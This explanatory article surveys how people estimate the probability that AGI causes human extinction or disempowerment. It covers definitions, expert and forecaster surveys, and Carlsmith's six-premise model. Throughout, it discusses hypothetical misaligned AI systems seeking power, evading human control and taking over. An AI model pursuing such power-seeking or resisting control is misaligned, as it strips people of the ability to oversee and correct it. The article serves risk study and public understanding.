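# The probability that humanity survives the development of AGI, and how people justify their estimates

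## What exactly is being estimated?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build it, and many people who build or study it think it could end very badly for humanity, perhaps in extinction. They often give the probability of such an outcome as a percentage. Their estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, partly because people are answering different questions.

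AGI has never had an agreed test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) reports that Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", and that Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects the definitions that forecasters now use. One is AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Another, common in expert surveys, is AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) draws on psychology instead and sets the standard at a well-educated adult's ability across ten areas, including reasoning and memory. The choice of definition affects forecasts. A February 2026 survey asked when AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the roles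 in the 2025 economy, and one respondent said that counting only computer jobs would make the date one to three years earlier, since robots would lag behind.

Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, including planning and research. Much of the worry about extinction concerns superintelligence, because AGI might quickly produce it by doing AI research. But *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, points out that human-level AIs could also defeat humans in a conflict if there were millions of them running large parts of the economy and the weapons systems.

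Whether powerful AI is dangerous depends heavily on alignment, which means getting an AI system to have the goals its makers intend. A misaligned system has other goals. The central fear is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes, whether or not people die.

### Credence and p(doom)

There are no past cases of AGI to count, so the percentages are credences, which are people's degrees of belief in a claim, expressed as probabilities. Credences are usually explained through bets. Someone with a credence of 10% in an event should consider odds of nine to one against it fair. This doesn't work for the end of the world, as *How to define p doom and why it matters* explains, because nobody would be left to collect on the bet. Scoring forecasters has a similar flaw. Scores can be read only if people survive, and in that case a forecaster who always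 gave the end of the world a probability of zero will look good.

The same essay avoids this problem with a thought experiment in which a genie offers to replace the real future with the spin of a wheel, which dooms the world with probability *p* and saves it otherwise. Everybody should spin if *p* is 0 and nobody should if *p* is 1, so each person switches from spinning to refusing at some value in between, and that value is their credence in doom. Someone at 50% would spin a wheel with a 49% chance of doom and refuse one at 51%. This gives the number a meaning without any payout, but only once someone defines "doom". The essay illustrates the difficulty with Elon Musk, who by its account would regard a permanent loss of control without extinction as a good outcome.

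The informal name for this credence is p(doom), from the mathematical notation P(X) for the probability of X. The earliest known use is from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler wondered on the forum LessWrong why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He was commenting on prophecies of the end of the world, not AI in particular. The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI in public. It reached a much larger audience in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people found out that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction, and an online panic followed.

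*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines p(doom) as the subjective probability that AI will cause "existentially catastrophic outcomes". In practice, that can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose the power to decide their own future. There is no standard method for estimating this probability. Two people who both say "20%" may therefore mean very different things, depending on which outcomes they count, by what date, and whether they assume that AGI is built at all.

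### Which outcome counts

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne separate four grades of bad outcome:

- **Extinction:** human life disappears completely.
- **Near-extinction:** the human population falls drastically over thousands of years.
- **Loss of autonomy:** AI systems become so dominant that humans can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny.
- **Loss of control:** AI systems hold political power over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

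Humanity fails to survive, in their sense of the word, if any of the first three happens, but loss of control alone does not count. Cappelen and colleagues note that "the stricter the notion of doom, the lower its probability". This is because every future in which humans die out is also one in which they fail to survive on the looser definition, but not the other way round. From here on, "survival" has its narrowest and plainest sense, that humans do not die out because of AI, unless a source uses the word differently.

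*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to regain it. Under this definition, people could stay alive and even prosper. If AI systems governed the world forever while people lived comfortable private lives, Cappelen and colleagues would say humanity had survived, but Sienicki and Sienicki would call it an existential catastrophe. People also disagree about whether disempowerment must be bad. In the February 2026 survey, one respondent put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that such a future might still have value. Another would not call it disempowerment if people's considered preferences kept a major influence on the future, even if today's kind of human were gone.

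A reader's comment under Isaac King's 2024 essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* illustrates where this leads with an invented dialogue. Alice and Bob both think disempowerment is very likely, and neither is much worried that AI will kill everyone. Alice reports a p(doom) of 90%, meaning disempowerment, while Bob reports 5%, meaning extinction. Alice concludes that Bob thinks disempowerment is unlikely, but he puts it at 95% and accepts it as a trade-off for having AI. They actually disagree about whether disempowerment is tolerable, which can't be seen from the two numbers.

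### By what date, and supposing what

King lists several things that p(doom) can mean, including AI killing everyone within five to ten years or within 80 to 200 years. King adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means AI killing everyone at any point in the future. Cappelen and colleagues use a time frame of a few thousand years. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, used a much shorter one, putting the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios. Axios also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Unlike Hubinger's estimate, Amodei's doesn't specify an outcome or a deadline, so readers can't tell from the numbers alone which of the two is more worried.

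The deadline also affects which arguments matter. If today's way of building AI turns out to be a dead end and AGI needs some new invention, a ten-year estimate should fall a great deal, but an estimate for the next few thousand years should hardly change, since there would be plenty of time to make the invention. Cappelen and colleagues similarly say that doubts about whether current language models can scale up to AGI may matter more for estimates about the coming decades than for those about the coming millennia.

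An estimate may also be conditional, meaning that it gives the probability of one thing supposing that another is true. "The chance of extinction if someone builds superintelligence" is conditional, and it can be very high for a person who thinks that nobody will build superintelligence soon, or that governments will stop it. Readers often miss such conditions when an estimate is quoted. When Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if it builds one "without more robust alignment", and that most people could then die. His forecast supposes that someone builds superintelligence and that alignment has not improved enough, and he does not say there how likely he thinks either of these is.

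### The estimate as a product

For extinction by way of a takeover, the parts fit together like this:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(AGI) × P(takeover given AGI) × P(extinction given takeover)

The formula treats AGI as necessary for a takeover, and its factors must refer to compatible dates. Someone who doubts that AGI is coming will give the first factor a low value. The second factor depends mostly on alignment and human control, and the third depends on what AI systems would do with people once they were in charge.

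For example, in 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly accepts his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of what would happen after a takeover, given in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Greenblatt guesses that the chance of literal extinction given a takeover is 25%, partly because an AI with even slight concern for humans might spare them. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 9% chance of a takeover that leads to extinction. A journalist could therefore accurately report Shlegeris's p(doom) as 35% or 9%, depending on whether "doom" means takeover or extinction. A third possible figure is about 17.5%, the chance that any one person dies this way, because Greenblatt expects that about half of all living people would die on average after a takeover.

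Greenblatt counts a takeover only if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and not if they acquire it through trades with humans that they largely honour. Extinction, in this estimate, means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. The 9% is therefore the chance of a takeover in the next ten years that eventually causes extinction, which is a much weaker claim than a 9% chance that humans will be extinct in ten years.

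Shlegeris's 35% is the product of the first two factors, so readers can't recover either factor from it alone. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive within ten years and puts the chance of takeover at 35% if it does. A second thinks AGI is only 50% likely in that time but puts the chance of takeover at 70% if it does arrive. Both forecasts come to 35%. The second forecaster would consider a ban on AGI far more urgent if AGI suddenly looked close, while the first would benefit more from learning how well alignment is going.

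AI could also do irreparable harm without a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish AI systems that pursue goals of their own from deliberate misuse by people, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems. For instance, a terrorist group could use AI to help make a biological weapon, with the AI doing just what the group asked. A full estimate of extinction from AI has to add the probabilities of these routes, minus any overlap. For Shlegeris, the other routes probably add little over the next ten years, since takeover is his main reason for expecting mass deaths in that time. *Against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a reply to a book that predicts near-certain extinction, instead puts most of the risk on misuse. It gives a p(doom) of 2.6%, which covers only misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and then perhaps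 another 8% for people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Quoting the 2.6% as the whole risk from AI would leave out about three quarters of it.

### Christiano's figures of 2023

After people misread some numbers Christiano had given on a podcast, he published a list in April 2023 with a separate guess for each outcome. In the list, "powerful AI" means AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

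| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that those AIs build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% extinction for other reasons; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

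The last two rows count ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, so they don't give the probability of these outcomes by any particular date. None of the rows is strictly a probability of extinction, because "most humans" means more than half, although Christiano loosely reuses the 9% as one in the last row. Dividing 11% by 22% gives a 50% chance that a takeover kills most people, which is a slight underestimate because the 11% leaves out any deaths after the first ten years.

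Christiano also told readers to treat his figures as having about half a significant digit, and said that on different days he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question. His figures account for the efforts he expected people to make to avoid a takeover. He thought that with no such effort at all, the 15% for systems that humans build would be more like 50%, though he was not sure that "no effort" described a coherent situation.

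Splitting the numbers up like this reveals disagreements that a single p(doom) would hide. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction before mid-century makes up at least three quarters of his doom estimate. In Christiano's list, the death of most people accounts for 20 of the 46 percentage points, or 43%, and outright extinction must account for less. The comparison is rough because the deadlines differ, but Christiano gives a bad future a much higher probability than Buterin does, while expecting a smaller share of bad futures to be deadly.

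Christiano's list did not stop the confusion. In 2023, TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put the 50% chance of doom from the podcast in its headline, and further down reported his 10–20% chance of a takeover that leaves many or most people dead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) listed the 50% among estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. The closest figure in Christiano's list is 11%, for a takeover that kills most people.

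## What numbers do people give?

Thousands of people have put a number on the risk from AI, mostly in surveys. The median estimate is about 5% among AI researchers and 25% among leading figures in AI safety. Estimates from the individuals whom journalists often quote range from 99.99% to about one in a million.

### AI researchers

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, such as the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. A journal published the results in October 2025, so a citation dated 2025 refers to opinions from 2023.

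All respondents received a general question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines will exist one day and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

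| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, supposing high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
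| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers, which raise a mean but hardly affect a median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the question with 1,321 responses ranged from 0% to 70%. The first version of the survey paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives the standard deviations, which measure how far answers typically lie from the mean. For the three direct questions they are 22 to 26 percentage points, larger than the means. A newspaper could accurately report that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, or at 16%, but neither number describes a shared opinion.

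The question about losing control of AI also drew higher answers than the broader question about AI advances. This is hard to defend, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Nobody contradicted themselves, since each question went to a different, randomly assigned group. But the gap of 3.2 points between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, which makes luck a poor explanation. Perhaps a concrete mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have read the question as supposing that humans had already lost control.

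The general question had the lowest mean of the four. If anything, it should have drawn higher answers than the direct ones, because its worst category covers any extremely bad outcome and respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be developed. One plausible reason for the low mean is that people had to divide 100% among five outcomes, including good ones, which makes it harder to give the worst one a big number on impulse.

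Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Only 15% of the researchers invited to the survey took part, which would distort the results if worried people were more likely to answer. The organizers tried to prevent this by paying participants and revealing little about the topic in advance, and they found no sign of a large bias. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so activists did not dominate the sample. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk did give higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. That might be because thinking about the subject makes people more worried, or because worried people think about it more.

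Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such wording promotes the idea of an existential threat. A team at University College London used an open question, asking over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threat was not the main answer. This is compatible with a median of 5%, because a person can give extinction a one-in-twenty chance and still worry more about misinformation. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario.

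A more serious problem is that the answers are three years old. The respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. AI has since solved several such problems, so they were wrong about at least one important part of how the technology would develop. Katja Grace led another round of the survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

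Opinion may have changed since the 2023 survey. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions differ, however, and a preference for slowing down can't be converted into a probability of extinction. The 2023 figures are still the ones to use for a probability from a broad sample of AI researchers.

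### People who work on AI safety

People who work on AI risk professionally give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Of those who answered, 59 allowed the organisers to publish their replies. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but nine people gave 70% or more.

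The least worried person in this group gave the same number as the median AI researcher in 2023. The most comparable question in the earlier survey asked about the next 100 years; the median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

The obvious objection to this survey is selection bias, since people who conclude that AI poses no great danger rarely go on to lead AI safety organisations. The organisers themselves warned that their sample leaned towards concern. One critic argued that they had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, asked them to read memos by central figures in that circle, polled them, and then presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the circle accounts for about 30% of the thinking on AI safety. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had determined which memos got the most attention, and that many people had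 probably answered the survey before reading any.

Another critic listed groups that the summit may have neglected, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, and the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. An attendee thought about half of the listed groups were decently represented. Inviting more people from all these groups would not obviously have lowered the median, since the MIRI circle is among the most pessimistic in the field and academics tend to be less pessimistic. However, the 59 were surely more worried than the average AI expert.

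Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, audience members answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference largely to who chose to attend, but also to changes in the question and more than two years of AI progress. One change was the addition of the word "unimpeded" in parentheses, which may have led people to imagine AI development with nobody holding it back.

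### A panel of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. In May and June 2026 the institute asked for the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

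| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are for an event far milder than extinction, one that could leave more than seven billion people alive. Nearly any extinction caused by AI would also meet the threshold, so the median expert's probability of extinction should be no higher than 10% even with rapid progress, and is probably a good deal lower. The safety leaders' 25% also includes futures in which nobody dies but humans permanently lose power, so the two groups could disagree about extinction much less than they appear to.

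In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments and societies have less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten people into acting. Superforecasters have tended to give lower figures for extinction itself. In a 2022 tournament, their median was 0.38% by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%.

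### Language models

Kauk asked 241 large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question about AI advances, word for word. Each model had to give a probability, a range it rated 90% likely to contain the right number, the most likely cause, and a short explanation. Kauk ran every query five times on 6 November 2026 and averaged the answers.

The models' estimates had a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The middle 90% of the estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the human researchers. Loss of control over AI was given as the most likely cause in 88% of answers. Competition between developers or countries was second but much less common, and hardly any answers gave deliberate misuse.

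This is weaker evidence for 10% than 241 independent estimates would be. If ten people each work out the same figure alone, their agreement is decent evidence for it, but if they all read it in the same newspaper, their agreement adds nothing to the newspaper's report. Kauk thinks the models resemble the newspaper readers. Developers train them on much the same human writing, probably including published surveys of experts, and then adjust how they answer. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Their figure also falls between the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16%, which is roughly what one would expect from a summary of published opinion.

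Two patterns are harder to explain as averaging. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. When models reasoned for longer, their best estimate hardly changed, but the top of their range went up. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models' estimates reflect some information about their own abilities, but says the data don't establish this. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates were closer together, which could simply mean that their training data overlap more.

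### The public and the events of September 2026

Polls of the public rarely ask for a percentage. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The 53% is the share of respondents who gave those answers, not the public's estimate of the risk. One person may call a 20% chance "somewhat likely" and another may reserve the phrase for 60%. The public also isn't consistently more pessimistic than experts. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%.

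The panic of September 2026 began on the 8th, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Coxon had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote (quoted in Common Dreams), accusing both of "gambling with our lives". Axios counted over 110 million views of the post.

Evan Hubinger, who still led alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with a critic's resignation letter, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability at over 10% for the next decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. He was worried about future systems and judged the risk from current ones to be low. Some people saw the statement as a public-relations blunder, and others as a way to advertise Anthropic's products as powerful shortly before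 the company sold shares to the public. Axios pointed out that prominent researchers had been giving similar figures for years. Its reporters also thought that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, while outsiders hear it as they would a 10% chance of a plane crashing, which would stop almost anyone from boarding.

Christiano joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon's post. That week he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He gave no percentage, and his 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of takeover had no deadline, so the two are hard to compare.

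Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, according to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In a poll published on 16 September, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

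### Individual estimates

Several websites collect estimates by well-known people. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, publishes the *List of p(doom) values*. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, hosts *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which has longer quotes from researchers, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gathered several figures during the September panic. In the table, "old" marks a figure from 2024 or earlier, and a dash means the person gave no reason alongside the number.

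| Person | Estimate | Outcome and time span | Date | Reason or remark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Existential catastrophe; no time span | Reported 2026 | Argues that nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely | Axios |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of MIRI | No exact figure; very high | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods; no time span | 2025 | Thinks nobody knows how to give such a system safe goals | If Anyone Builds It; PauseAI |
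| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | Over 80% | "p(doom)", with no definition or time span | 2023 (old) | Had said about 20% two years earlier | If Anyone Builds It |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 70% | "AI doom"; no time span | 2023 (old) | Calls estimates below about 20% "very unreasonable" | If Anyone Builds It |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years | September 2026 | Supposes no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Klainerman |
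| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction; no time span | Reported October 2026 | – | Klainerman |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 50% | AI "wiping us all out"; "undefined time period" | 2024 (old) | Expects AI to end up running "all our critical infrastructure" | If Anyone Builds It |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Over 50%; elsewhere 10–20% | Existential threat; extinction; no time span | 2024 (old); reported 2026 | Calls all such numbers gut feeling | If Anyone Builds It; Axios |
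| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly"; no time span | 2025 | – | Axios |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | About 20% | "Turns out catastrophic"; no time span | 2023 (old) | Had asked for arguments not to worry and found none convincing | If Anyone Builds It |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | About 20% | Krakovna's own death from AI before 2100 | 2023 (old) | "2100 is very far away", given the speed of progress | If Anyone Builds It |
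| Elon Musk, xAI | Around 20% | "p(doom)", with no definition or time span | Reported 2026 | – | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years | September 2026 | No plan yet for controlling superintelligence | Axios |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction; no time span | September 2026 | – | The Jerusalem Post |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Close to zero | "p(doom)", with no definition or time span | Reported 2026 | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |
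| Joshua Achiam, OpenAI | About one in a million | Misaligned AGI kills everyone by 2032 | Undated | – | Another person's summary of Achiam's view |

Yudkowsky's estimate is the hardest to determine. Hinton once attributed 99.999% confidence to him, but If Anyone Builds It rejects this as "an insane degree of confidence" without offering another number. PauseAI ranks his estimate just below Yampolskiy's and above the risk of dying in ten rounds of Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each round, that risk is about 84%, so the ranking implies a higher figure for Yudkowsky.

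Achiam's one in a million covers only a few years and one mechanism, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures near the top. The person who summarised it also didn't know the reasoning behind it. Achiam might have thought that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2032, that misaligned AI wouldn't try to take over, or that a takeover would leave some people alive. Each would imply something quite different about the risk after 2032.

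People also differ in whether their estimates count on humanity acting to prevent a catastrophe. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, puts the chance of doom at 40% and says the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'", so his figure for doom would be much higher if he thought a pause impossible. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single figures because one person may give a high number thinking the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another thinking it could but won't. Readers who assume that everyone means the first may give up on averting a preventable disaster.

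*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) opens by contrasting Yampolskiy, whose P(doom) it gives as 99%, with LeCun, whose estimate is much lower. It reports a survey of AI experts designed to find out why they disagree. Many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. This may explain some of the low estimates, but it can hardly explain LeCun's, since he has argued about AI risk in public for years.

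### The same numbers as chances of survival

Subtracting each estimate from 100% gives the chance of avoiding the outcome. The median chance is 95% among AI researchers in 2023, 90% among language models, and 75% among safety leaders. The chance of survival in the narrow sense is at least this high in each case, because all three figures for doom also include futures in which humans live on without power. Hubinger gives humanity less than a 90% chance of getting through the next ten years, and Williams gives it a 30% chance of getting through the next three if nobody slows AI down. At the extremes, Yampolskiy gives humanity a one in ten thousand chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and Achiam's figure amounts to 99.9999% by 2032.

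Some large disagreements look small when estimates are stated as chances of survival. A 5% risk is 50,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million risk, but the corresponding chances of survival, 95% and 99.9999%, are only about five percentage points apart. The opposite happens among pessimists. Yampolskiy's probability of doom is reported as both 99% and 99.99%, which look almost the same, but the corresponding chances of survival, 1% and 0.01%, differ by a factor of a hundred.

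## How is an estimate built from smaller judgements?

Most of the people quoted so far gave a number without showing how they reached it. A few split the question into steps, estimated a probability for each step and multiplied the results. This makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it also allows errors typical of the method, which can make the answer several times too high or too low.

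### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considered one route to catastrophe by 2070. Power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI system that makes plans and has the wrong goals might try to take power from people and keep it.

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. They beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

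1. **It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.** This comes from his own forecast of AI progress.
2. **There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.** Many useful tasks seem to need planning and an understanding of the world. The other 20% mostly covers futures in which collections of specialised systems do those tasks instead.
3. **It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.** He expects perfect alignment to be very hard. But developers only need systems that behave well in the situations they actually meet, and testing should reveal many problems in advance.
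4. **Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage: 65%.** Smaller accidents would probably come first and give people time to react, but he doubts that every company and country would be careful.
5. **The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered: 40%.** A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still very far from the end of human control.
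6. **This is an existential catastrophe: 95%.** He says he hasn't thought about this one very much.

The product is 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that causes a catastrophe without meeting all six premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to over 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises. Setting the first premise to 100% would raise the original total only to 8%, so he had probably become more worried about later steps as well. He also warned that the numbers were unstable. The total was 1% with optimistic inputs and 40% with pessimistic ones, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

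Twelve reviewers gave their own figures, including the forecaster Eli Lifland in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises, and Carlsmith discussed their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The last column gives the overall figure each person or group stated, which sometimes differs from the product of the six figures.

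| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment much harder | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
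| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
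| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The other two reviewers' answers don't fit the columns. Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, merged the premises into three and got more than 77%, nearly four million times Thorstad's total. A second anonymous reviewer got less than 0.001%.

Most of that gap comes from two premises. Thorstad gave 0.1% to the claim that alignment is much harder and 0.5% to the claim that the damage would grow into permanent disempowerment. If Thorstad had given both premises 40%, as Carlsmith did, the total would be 0.7%, about 32,000 times as high. The people in the table differ much less about whether companies will want to build such systems.

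Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both ended at 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace mainly doubted that APS systems would be possible by 2070, while the anonymous reviewer thought they almost certainly would be and expected people to correct them before they did great damage.

According to the Alignment Newsletter, the safety researcher Rohin Shah assigned his own probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3%, later adjusted to about 4%. That is close to Carlsmith's 5%, but half of the twelve reviewers gave 2% or less, and a third gave 12% or more.

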